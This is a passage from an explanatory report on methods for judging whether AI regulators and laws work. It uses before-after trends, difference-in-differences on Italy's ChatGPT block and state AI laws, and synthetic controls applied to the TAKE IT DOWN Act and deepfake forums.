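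The outcome also included many deaths that OSHA could hardly prevent. Leeth notes that in 2010, transport incidents caused 40% of deaths at work, and assaults and other violence caused 18%. About 22% of the deaths were among the self-employed, whom OSHA doesn't cover. Counting only employees killed by falls, machinery or toxic substances would have given the method a better chance of detecting any effect OSHA had. Similarly, an evaluation of an AI body could count only incidents involving the models and dangers that body works on.

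Two problems with the data make the comparison even less reliable. The death rate fell from 9.0 in 1990 to 4.9 in 1995, but the source changed in between, from National Safety Council estimates to a government census of deaths. A comparison of 1970 with 2013 therefore counts the effect of that change as lives saved. The choice of denominator also matters. Kniesner and Leeth's 1995 article gave rates of 6.8 for 1970 and 3.5 for 1993, which it labels as per worker but which are probably deaths per 100,000 residents. That series fell by 49%, while deaths per worker fell by 56%.

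Coal mining is a more favourable case. Congress gave federal mine inspectors much stronger powers in 1969, and the death rate in coal mines was about 50% lower in 1971–1975 than in 1966–1970, according to the CDC. This is a raw comparison, but the long-run trend can't explain much of the drop. Death rates across all mining fell about 13-fold between 1911–1915 and 1996–1997, or roughly 3% a year, which would give a fall of about 14% over five years. Bad luck in the late 1960s could explain some of the rest. Still, a drop this large and fast is much better evidence of an effect than a slight change in the slope of a national trend.

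### Car safety rules and the missing lives

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The national death rate did not visibly drop in response, according to the road-safety site Science Serving Society. The one sharp drop came in 1974, after the oil embargo led people to drive more slowly.

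The missing drop is only weak evidence of failure, because the rules applied only to new cars. If a regulated car is 20% less deadly and drivers replace a tenth of all cars each year, the national death rate falls by about 2% in the first year and another 2% in the second. Because the death rate was already falling, an evaluator looking for an immediate change in 1968 could easily miss an effect that small, even if the rules worked.

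Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) used a more careful projection, relating the death rate to economic and other variables instead of just extending the past trend. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he explains that he had his research assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit.

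Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices, but Peltzman concluded that other changes offset this saving almost completely. His time series suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster and take more chances.

The theory allows for this result but doesn't require it. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an economics textbook chapter, models a driver who weighs the risk of an accident against faster and more enjoyable driving. If cars become twice as safe and driving stays the same, the risk falls from 50% to 25%. With the preferences in the textbook, the driver speeds up until the risk is back at 50%. With other preferences, the risk would fall only partway to 25%, so only data can show how much of the benefit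 remains.

Peltzman's critics disputed his projection. Joksch's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) rebuilt his time-series equations and found them too unstable for prediction. Some of the explanatory variables were correlated with each other, and important ones were missing. When two variables move together, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression, so the regression can fit past data well and still predict badly once they stop moving together.

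Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, gave the most specific diagnosis. Peltzman's death rates combined vehicles that the rules covered with vehicles they didn't, including motorcycles, and his equations used questionable proxies. Robertson separated cars from motorcycles, dropped the proxies, and found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths.

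Suppose that safety rules cut deaths in cars from 100 to 85 while a motorcycle boom raises motorcycle deaths from 5 to 20. The combined total is 105 in both years, so the benefit of safer cars seems to have vanished, and reckless driving looks like a natural explanation even if nobody drove any differently.

*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) found that Peltzman's result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. Its own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. The disagreement therefore came from how the studies modelled the counterfactual, meaning which deaths they counted together and which variables they used to predict them. Robertson's reversal came from changing both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

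The critics make the stronger case against complete offsetting, but some offsetting may be real. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some in their own time series, though the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or none. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting, but that most had relied on aggregate data, which had caused the earlier problems.

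*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) compared deaths per mile in regulated and unregulated vehicles, using records on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. Robertson estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Because old and new cars shared the same roads, fuel prices and speed limits, he didn't need to project what the national death rate would have been without the rules, but he had to assume that drivers of regulated and unregulated cars were otherwise similar after his adjustments.

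## How can places or firms without the new body serve as a comparison?

Places and firms that a new body doesn't act on can serve as a comparison group, as unregulated vehicles did in Robertson's study. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group over the same period. Anything that moves both groups by the same amount, such as the release of a popular new model, cancels out.

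Suppose a country with 100 serious AI incidents a year opens a regulator and a neighbouring country doesn't.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the regulator | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Country without it | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Difference | 50 | 55 | +5 |

Assuming the first country's count would also have risen by 25 without the regulator, it would have reached 125. It reached 130, so the regulator's estimated effect is five extra incidents.

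Write T for the treated country, C for the comparison country and Y0 for an outcome without the regulator. The method estimates the counterfactual by assuming parallel trends:

Y0(T, after) − Y0(T, before) = Y0(C, after) − Y0(C, before)

Rearranging gives Y0(T, after) = 100 + (75 − 50) = 125. The two countries can have very different levels of harm, as long as harm would have changed by the same amount in both without the regulator. The calculation also assumes that the regulator did not affect the 100 or the 75. It would have affected the 100 if firms changed their behaviour in anticipation of the regulator opening, and the 75 if it also changed harm in the neighbouring country (a spillover).

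The parallel trends assumption can easily fail because governments don't create regulators at random. A government that expects incidents to rise unusually fast has more reason to create one, and the rise it expected will then look like harm done by the regulator.

With many units and periods, evaluators usually estimate the same thing with a regression:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β·D_it + ε_it

α_i is the usual level of unit i, λ_t is the amount period t adds to every unit, and D_it is 1 if unit i has the body in period t and 0 otherwise. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. With the four numbers above, it gives β = 5.

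### Absolute or relative change

The same four numbers also support the opposite conclusion. Incidents rose by 30% in the country with the regulator and by 50% in the country without it. If incidents in the first country would also have risen by 50% without the regulator, to 150, then the regulator prevented 20 incidents, a 13% reduction (1.30 ÷ 1.50 = 0.87).

Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different versions of parallel trends. Two countries that start at 50 and 100 incidents cannot grow by the same number and also by the same percentage, unless neither grows at all. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the choice of scale stops mattering essentially only if treatment is as good as random, if the distribution of untreated outcomes stays the same over time, or if the population divides into one group that meets the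 first condition and another that meets the second. None of these is likely to hold for new AI bodies.

Evaluators therefore have to justify their choice of scale, preferably from knowledge of how the harm arises. The relative scale is right if incidents grow in proportion to the number of users, because when use grows by half in both countries, incidents should too. The absolute scale suits a source of harm that adds about the same number of incidents everywhere, such as a gang that targets each country equally often. For AI, the relative scale is usually the better starting point because growth in use drives much of the growth in incidents.

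Earlier years can also help an evaluator choose between comparing percentage changes and absolute changes. If incidents had risen from 80 to 100 in the first country and from 40 to 50 in the second, both would have grown by 25% but by different amounts, which favours comparing percentages. Another option is a comparison country that starts at a similar level. If the neighbour had gone from 100 to 150, both scales would give a counterfactual of 150. As with the shape of a trend, the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing any results.

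### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The best-known use of this design on an AI rule concerns one action by an existing regulator. Italy's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Developers in neighbouring countries kept access, so they could serve as a comparison.

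*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It covers the Monday and Tuesday before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison users, about half the average chance of 2.4%. The difference had disappeared by the Wednesday after the block.

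The 50% figure is very imprecise, with a 95% margin of error that runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky also estimated effects on three broader measures of activity, for users with and without an organisation and over two time windows. Of the 16 estimates, only the fall in releases was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 estimates.

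A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain as a comparison country and used data from four working days on each side of the block. They found no overall effect on output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise. The pattern did not appear when Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the block had happened on other dates, and dropping any one comparison country did not change the result.

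Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block and found the opposite for beginners.

| Study | Comparison countries | Working time compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | 2 days before, 2 after | Any software release that day | About −50%, only for users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | 4 days before, 4 after | Any output that day | No clear change overall; about +10% at first for the less experienced |
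| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during | Number of contributions a week | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for novices |

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a window of a few days misses effects that build up over a development cycle. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own data output had already fallen by 8% in the first week of the block, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The choice of outcome probably also matters. If a developer goes from five contributions a day to three, that counts as a 40% fall in one study and no change in the other. The studies also defined beginners differently.

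All three had tens of thousands of user records or more, but only one country, Italy, had a block. A strike or holiday in Italy alone that week would affect thousands of programmers at once. The usual margins of error don't allow for that because they treat each developer as a separate piece of evidence.

Some Italians also got around the block. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day, on Google's relative scale. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9% over the week. Circumvention hides part of the effect of losing the tool. If 30% of developers kept using ChatGPT and the rest lost 10% of their output, for example, the average fall would be only 7%. But the block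 also made people lose time setting up VPNs, and Kreitmeir and Raschky first thought this explained most of the short drop in releases.

A closer comparison is possible when people inside and outside the country do the same job. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that during Italy's block on ChatGPT, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. News about the company reaches both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

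These studies measure some of the negative effects of one regulatory action but not what Italians gained in privacy, so they can't show whether the block was worthwhile. They are also dated, since the chatbot had been public for four months when Italy blocked it, and a similar block today could have very different effects.

### What earlier periods can check

Evaluators often test parallel trends with an event-study plot, which shows separate estimates of the gap between treated and comparison units for each week or year, usually relative to the gap in the last period before the new body started. If the groups were moving together before then, the earlier estimates should be close to that baseline.

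Bonabi and colleagues published such estimates for the eight weeks before the block. Averaging their productivity figures in blocks of four weeks gives:

| Period | Italian output relative to the comparison (last week before the block = 1) |
|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before the block | 1.04 |
| Weeks 4 to 1 before | 0.99 |
| Four weeks of the block | 0.95 |
| Four weeks after | 1.01 |

None of the earlier weeks differed significantly from the baseline, and Bonabi and colleagues took this as support for parallel trends. But each weekly estimate had a margin of error of about 8%, so the test would often miss a difference as large as the 6.4% effect they were looking for. The earlier weeks also drifted downward, from 1.04 to 0.99. Compared with only the last four weeks before the block, the fall after it began is about 4%. If the drift of roughly 1% a week had continued through April, it would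 explain the whole fall.

The recovery after OpenAI restored access is the best evidence against that explanation, because a steady drift would not have reversed in the same month. The block probably reduced output, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the headline figure makes it seem.

A clear divergence in the earlier periods of an event-study plot is therefore a good reason to distrust the comparison, but a flat plot does not guarantee that the comparison is sound. The groups may still have diverged modestly, and data from earlier periods cannot reveal a shock that hit one group in the same week as the body opened. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) covers methods for calculating how far parallel trends could fail before a result changes. In the Italian case, a failure no larger than the existing drift would be enough to erase the estimate for the block.

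### Rules that start at different times

AI laws rarely take effect everywhere at once. California's law for frontier developers, for example, took effect a year before those of New York and Illinois. These staggered starts give evaluators several natural experiments, but they can also lead to badly wrong answers.

In this hypothetical example, incidents would rise by 10 a year in every state if no state had a regulator. A regulator prevents 10 incidents in its first year and 30 in its second.

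| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (regulator opens in year 2) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| State B (regulator opens in year 3) | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| State C (no regulator) | 100 | 110 | 120 |

From year 1 to year 2, incidents stayed level in A and rose by 10 in B, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of −10 for A. From year 2 to year 3, incidents stayed level in B and fell by 10 in A, so using A as the comparison gives +10 for B. But incidents fell in A only because its regulator was becoming more effective. With only A and B in the data, the two-way fixed effects regression averages the −10 and the +10 and estimates an effect of zero, although both regulators prevented incidents in every year they operated.

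Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this regression is always a weighted average of such two-by-two comparisons, including those that use already-treated units as the comparison. Those particular comparisons don't bias the estimate if the effect arrives at once and stays constant, because the effect then adds nothing to A's change from year 2 to year 3. They do bias it when effects grow or fade, and a new body's effects probably grow as it hires staff and companies learn what it wants.

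Adding state C helps but does not solve the problem. With all three states, the regression gives the −30 effect no weight, so its estimate is −10, while the average of the three true effects (−10, −30 and −10) is about −17.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a way around this, also in 2021. Their method estimates a separate effect, in each later period, for each group of units that got a body at the same time. It takes the group's change since its last period without the body and subtracts the change over the same time in units that have no body yet or never get one. For A in year 3, this gives (90 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −30. For B it gives (110 − 110) − (120 − 110) = −10. The evaluator then averages the effects, choosing the weights openly. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's power demand, used a related approach. It built a separate dataset around each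 AI model release and kept only regions that other releases had not recently affected.

These methods still need a clean comparison. Without state C, there is none for year 3, so they can't estimate anything for that year. They also rely on the parallel trends assumption.

The closest recent example for AI rules is a study of American state laws on AI in elections. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, used detection software to score how much AI-generated material 12,977 candidates put out from 2023 to 2025. Over several years, 26 states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in campaigns or require a label on it. A two-way fixed effects regression showed no clear overall difference in AI content when a law was in force. Candidates for federal office used slightly less under such laws, and state and municipal candidates showed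 no detectable difference.

They warn that these results are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour, and there are good reasons to agree. The laws mostly concern deceptive material, but the outcome was all detectable AI content, so a campaign could fully obey a law without its score changing. The data contain no Texas candidates from before the state passed its law in 2019, so Texas can enter the regression only as an already-treated comparison. The federal result rests on hardly any before-and-after information, because only 18 of the 888 House candidates, and no Senate candidates, ran outside 2024.

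### When the comparison places change too

The table at the start of this section assumed that the regulator left the neighbouring country alone. This is doubtful for frontier AI because a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere. Difference-in-differences actually estimates

effect on the treated units − effect on the comparison units

If a regulator makes a model safer, preventing 20 incidents at home and 15 in a neighbouring country that uses the same model, comparing the two countries gives an estimated effect of −20 − (−15) = −5 incidents. If the neighbour benefits just as much, the estimate is zero. The estimate therefore shrinks as the benefits spread, and a rule that improved a model worldwide could look useless.

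Spillovers can also make a body look better than it is. If a regulator prevents 20 incidents at home, but criminals respond to the stricter rules by moving to a neighboring country and causing 10 extra incidents there, using that neighbor as the comparison gives an estimate of −20 − 10 = −30. The regulator actually prevented only 10 incidents across the two countries.

For American frontier laws, the first kind of spillover seems more likely. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by the startup lobbying group Engine, reports that when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, it described such laws as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. If OpenAI is right, comparing Illinois with Ohio would show little difference even if the law worked well. The Italian block avoided this problem because OpenAI could switch off access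 country by country. Election laws suit state comparisons better than frontier laws do, since a candidate for governor campaigns in only one state.

Some outcomes have no place that can serve as a comparison. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched millions of public records on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and found only about 1,500 that explicitly mention the EU's AI Act. Their study describes how developers respond to the law but has no comparison group. A model's page is the same for a reader in Paris as for one in Tokyo, so subtracting a non-European trend would also remove some of the law's effect.

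Comparing firms is often better than comparing places, because firms make the decisions. For New York, an evaluator could compare changes in safeguards at firms above and below the revenue threshold, counting all of each firm's products wherever it sells them. This avoids the problem of spillovers between places, but firms can still affect one another. Engine notes that rules on the largest models also affect startups that build on them, and a small developer may copy a large rival's safety framework because its customers expect one. Both effects would push the estimate towards zero. There are also very few frontier developers, so one company's change of policy could determine the result.

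Comparisons within a single product avoid some of these problems. Suppose a safety institute tests a model's safeguards against biological misuse but not its safeguards against fraud. Before the tests, an expert needs one hour to defeat either set. Afterwards, the expert needs six hours for the biological safeguards and two for the fraud safeguards. The first time rose sixfold and the second twofold, so the estimated effect of the tests is a threefold improvement. A company-wide safety push that strengthened both sets by the same factor would cancel out. The estimate would be too low if engineers used what they learned from the biological tests to strengthen the fraud safeguards, and too high if they neglected the fraud safeguards to prepare for the tests.

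Evaluators can also combine comparisons within and between places. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* studied the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, by comparing industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. This "triple difference" removes anything that affected all European industries alike, such as a weak economy. After the law, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-reliant industries, relative to the comparisons. Part of this difference could be a spillover. If an investor moves ten deals from European data companies to American ones, the gap widens by 20, because Europe loses ten deals and the comparison gains ten.

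## When can a synthetic control stand in for the missing comparison?

Often no single country, firm or website resembles the treated one closely enough to serve as its comparison. Alberto Abadie, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors developed the synthetic control, a weighted average of several imperfect comparison units. The evaluator picks the weights that make this average match the treated unit's past as closely as possible. The units available for the average are called the donor pool.

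*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method by estimating how much income West Germany lost by reunifying with East Germany in 1990. This requires an estimate of what West Germans' income would have been without reunification. A simple average of 16 other rich countries is a poor stand-in, because their income per person averaged about $13,700 in 1981–90, against $15,800 in West Germany. A mixture of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) comes within $10 of the West German figure and tracks West German income from 1960 until reunification. After 1990 West German income fell below that of the mixture, and the gap is the estimated loss.

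### From weights to an effect

In a hypothetical case, a country with 70 serious AI incidents a year opens a regulator. Two donor countries without one have 50 and 100 incidents. The donors' weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the only mixture that gives 70 is 60% of the first and 40% of the second (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70). The evaluator then applies the same weights to the donors' later counts.

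| | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.6 | 50 | 60 |
| Donor B | 0.4 | 100 | 130 |
| Synthetic control | | 70 | 88 |
| Country with the regulator | | 70 | 80 |
| Gap | | 0 | −8 |

The estimated effect is eight fewer incidents. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of the donors would have given an expected count of 90 incidents using absolute changes, or about 89 using percentage changes. The synthetic control starts at the same level as the treated country, so absolute and percentage changes both give 88 and the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them.

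With many donors and periods, a computer searches for the weights w_j that minimise

Σ (Y_1t − Σ w_j·Y_jt)², with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ w_j = 1

Y_1t is the treated unit's outcome in period t, Y_jt is donor j's, and the outer sum covers only periods before the start date. The effect in any later period is Y_1t − Σ w_j·Y_jt. Evaluators can also match on other predictors of the outcome, as Abadie and his co-authors did with trade, inflation and schooling in the German case.

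The limits on the weights stop the evaluator from projecting beyond the data. If the treated country had started at 140 incidents, no mixture of 50 and 100 could match it. A regression that allowed negative weights could still match it exactly, by giving donor A a weight of −0.8 and donor B a weight of 1.8. Abadie advises against the standard method when the match is poor, which is easy to see. The limits also tend to leave most donors with no weight, so readers can more easily question the few that remain. Someone who thinks reunification hurt Austria by diverting West German investment to the East can see that Austria makes up 42% of the comparison and conclude that the estimated loss is too low.

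The synthetic control needs to follow the treated unit for a long time before treatment. A match in a single year proves little, since the treated country might have been falling through 70 while the donors were rising. With many donors and few earlier periods, some mixture will nearly always fit, because it can match random bumps as well as the underlying trend. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) makes this kind of over-fitting a central concern of its advice to practitioners, along with checks that can validate a synthetic control.

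One check is a placebo test with an earlier start date. Abadie did this for German reunification, treating it as if it had happened in 1980. The synthetic control still followed West Germany closely until 1990, and the gap between them opened at about the right time even though the calculation didn't use the true date.

### Placebo runs and the smallest possible p-value

With one treated unit, the usual margins of error don't apply, so evaluators run placebo tests on the donors. They pretend that each donor in turn opened a regulator on the same date, build a synthetic control for it, and record the gap between the two. If a regulator has an effect, its country's gap should stand out from the donors' gaps.

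Some donors match their own synthetic controls badly even before the start date, so a large gap afterwards is weak evidence of an effect. Abadie therefore divides each unit's typical error after the date by its typical error before. A country whose synthetic control missed by 2 incidents before and 10 after has a ratio of 5. A donor whose synthetic control missed by 6 before and 12 after has a larger gap but a ratio of only 2, so its gap is less remarkable. The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's.

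With J donors there are J + 1 units, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). Nine donors give a minimum of 0.10, and an evaluator needs at least 19 to reach the customary 0.05. The German example has 16, so its p-value could not have fallen below 1/17, or 0.059, however large the effect. These p-values give the probability of so extreme a rank by chance only if every unit was equally likely to be the treated one, and countries aren't assigned to treatment at random.

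### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and a deepfake site's closure

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) applies the method to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law that makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used 28 April 2025 as the start date because the House of Representatives passed the bill that day and President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it.

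A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. By November 2023 it had hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). According to its closing notice, the site had lost data and a service provider had permanently cut it off. The provider may have acted because of the new law, but nobody has confirmed this.

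Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the two events reduced deepfake activity on three other forums. These were the anonymous message board 4chan and two sites they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly activity for 48 weeks, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, 25 before the start date and 23 after.

The treated units were the parts of each forum that carry deepfakes, and the donors were the other pornographic sections of the same forum. These donors were a sensible choice because anything that brings more visitors to a whole forum should raise activity in both. On 4chan, the treated unit was a board where people ask others for sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 of its opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of a person. Most seemed to concern private individuals, such as partners, classmates and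 colleagues.

They dropped donors with too little activity, along with placebo runs that fitted much worse than the treated unit's run. This left 9 to 55 donors for each comparison. "Newly active" contributors in the table below are people who hadn't posted for two months.

| Series | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank of the error ratio | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
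| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active deepfake contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
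| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

Five of the seven series rose further above their synthetic controls than any donor did, relative to how closely each had matched its control beforehand. The gap in Website A's deepfake section was about half of normal weekly activity, which averaged roughly 1,500 posts over the year. On 4chan, the gap was about a third of normal weekly activity. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" posts on Website B did not change significantly.

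Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the 4chan result as significant because its p-value, 0.100, is the lowest possible with ten boards. That value means only that the request board had the largest ratio of the ten. The seven results together are stronger evidence. If each treated series were equally likely to take any rank, the chance of ranking first would be 1/10 for the first row, 1/27 for the second, and so on, and the expected number of first places would be about 0.25. There were five. The series overlap, so they aren't seven independent pieces of evidence, but it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to luck. Something probably affected deepfake activity in 2025 that did not affect other pornography on the same forums.

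### Whether the activity moved or simply grew

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mainly displaced deepfake activity to other platforms, and that activity also grew overall. Earlier cases make this plausible. MrDeepfakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In 2018, two large sites for commercial sex advertising closed within weeks of an American anti-trafficking law, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors.

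But former MrDeepfakes contributors moving to other sites can explain only part of the increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, which is about 130 posts a week if it covers all seven years of the site's life. Website A alone gained more than five times that number of weekly posts. It also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks (111.2 × 23), more than MrDeepfakes ever had, although the same person can count twice. A MrDeepfakes post, often a whole video, may represent more work than a post elsewhere, and some people who had only watched may have started to upload.

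Another difficulty is that Website A's deepfake posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore re-ran the analysis with a start date of 16 March 2025, the deadline under British law for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. Abadie recommends moving the start date back when people may have reacted early. The method lets the gap vary over time, so a start date that is too early doesn't bias the estimate.

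| Website A | Weekly gap, 28 April start | Weekly gap, 16 March start | Error ratio, 28 April | Error ratio, 16 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | +737.1 | +762.7 | 79.1 | 634.9 |
| Newly active contributors | +111.2 | +102.7 | 25.8 | 201.7 |

The average gaps barely changed, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign that the increase is robust even if they can't tie it to one date. The ratios rose eightfold, but this is weaker evidence for an effect than it looks, because most of the rise probably comes from a smaller denominator, which measures the error in the "before" period. With the April date, that period included six weeks in which the section was already pulling away, which worsened the fit. Removing those weeks shows more clearly that Website A diverged, but makes it less likely that the April vote or the May shutdown started the divergence. Users may have anticipated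 the American law, or the British deadline may have affected them, but another cause could also have begun in March.

The most obvious alternative explanation is better AI. If a new image generator made deepfakes easier to produce in the spring of 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster while sections for other pornography did not, and no mixture of the donors could have reproduced this. If better tools alone would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A, then the law and the shutdown prevented about 263 posts a week (737 − 1,000). The study cannot directly rule this out, because nearly all the AI content on these forums is in the treated group.

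Website B gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, which can include pictures of people who don't exist, and the law isn't about those. The "Fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like someone else, is much closer to the law's target, and its use didn't change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro caution that users choose their own tags, so some may have avoided "Fakes" and "Celebrities" after the law passed. Posts would then have moved between tags without any change in what people shared.

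The 4chan result is hard to interpret because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. The request board had been slightly below its synthetic control before the outage, then overtook it and kept growing through May. The increase could be an effect of the law and the shutdown, but people who had waited almost two weeks to make requests might also have returned faster than people who browse other boards.

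Donors on the same forum can also be contaminated. The law covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and some donor sections probably contain real images posted without consent. If the law discouraged those posts, the synthetic control would be too low and the increase in deepfakes would look too large. If newcomers from MrDeepfakes also posted in the donor sections, the increase would look too small.

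Even a perfect synthetic control would estimate only the combined effect of the law and the shutdown. The law could have reduced activity on Website A by 200 posts a week while the shutdown added 937, or the law could have done nothing while the shutdown added 737. The estimate would be +737 either way. Data from the three forums also can't show how deepfake activity changed overall, since that would require subtracting the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed. The study's best-supported finding is that activity on three sites that stayed open did not visibly decline in the first five months.

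### A study that ended before the removal duty began

The bill became law on 19 May 2025, but it gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and announced that enforcement had begun on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Platforms must now remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

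Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites, which is unsurprising because their data end on 30 September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to carry them out. Their results concern a criminal ban, the prospect of enforcement, and the loss of one large site, and provide almost no evidence about the FTC's work.

The later evidence is mostly about outputs. In the week before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large platforms, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. A day after the deadline, it sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, argues that the problem persists, citing a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that could make deepfakes. This is an opinion piece without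 a counterfactual, and the number of available apps is a poor measure of compliance with a duty to remove images.

A repeat of the study in December 2026 would have about 28 weeks of data from after the duty began. It could also use differences between the sites. Website A has no procedure for removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. Website B seems to honour requests, and publishes a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. 4chan explains how to request removal, but its posts disappear within days regardless. If the FTC's enforcement works through removals, its effect should appear on Website B first. A fall of the same size on Website A would suggest some other cause, or that users fear prosecution.

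### Trying the method on a national safety institute

A synthetic control seems well suited to evaluating a national institute, since there is one treated country and many possible donors, but a country that has adopted a similar policy can't serve as a donor. In a study of California's 1988 tobacco programme, Abadie and his co-authors left out states that had started large programmes of their own. For the UK institute, the same rule would exclude the other members of the international network, which the AI Security Institute lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

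Few countries outside that group host a frontier developer. China does, but it has its own AI rules, so it isn't an untreated donor. An evaluator could still use countries such as Brazil or Switzerland as donors to study AI-related harm to the public, but people there use many of the same models, so spillovers would shrink the estimate as they do in difference-in-differences.

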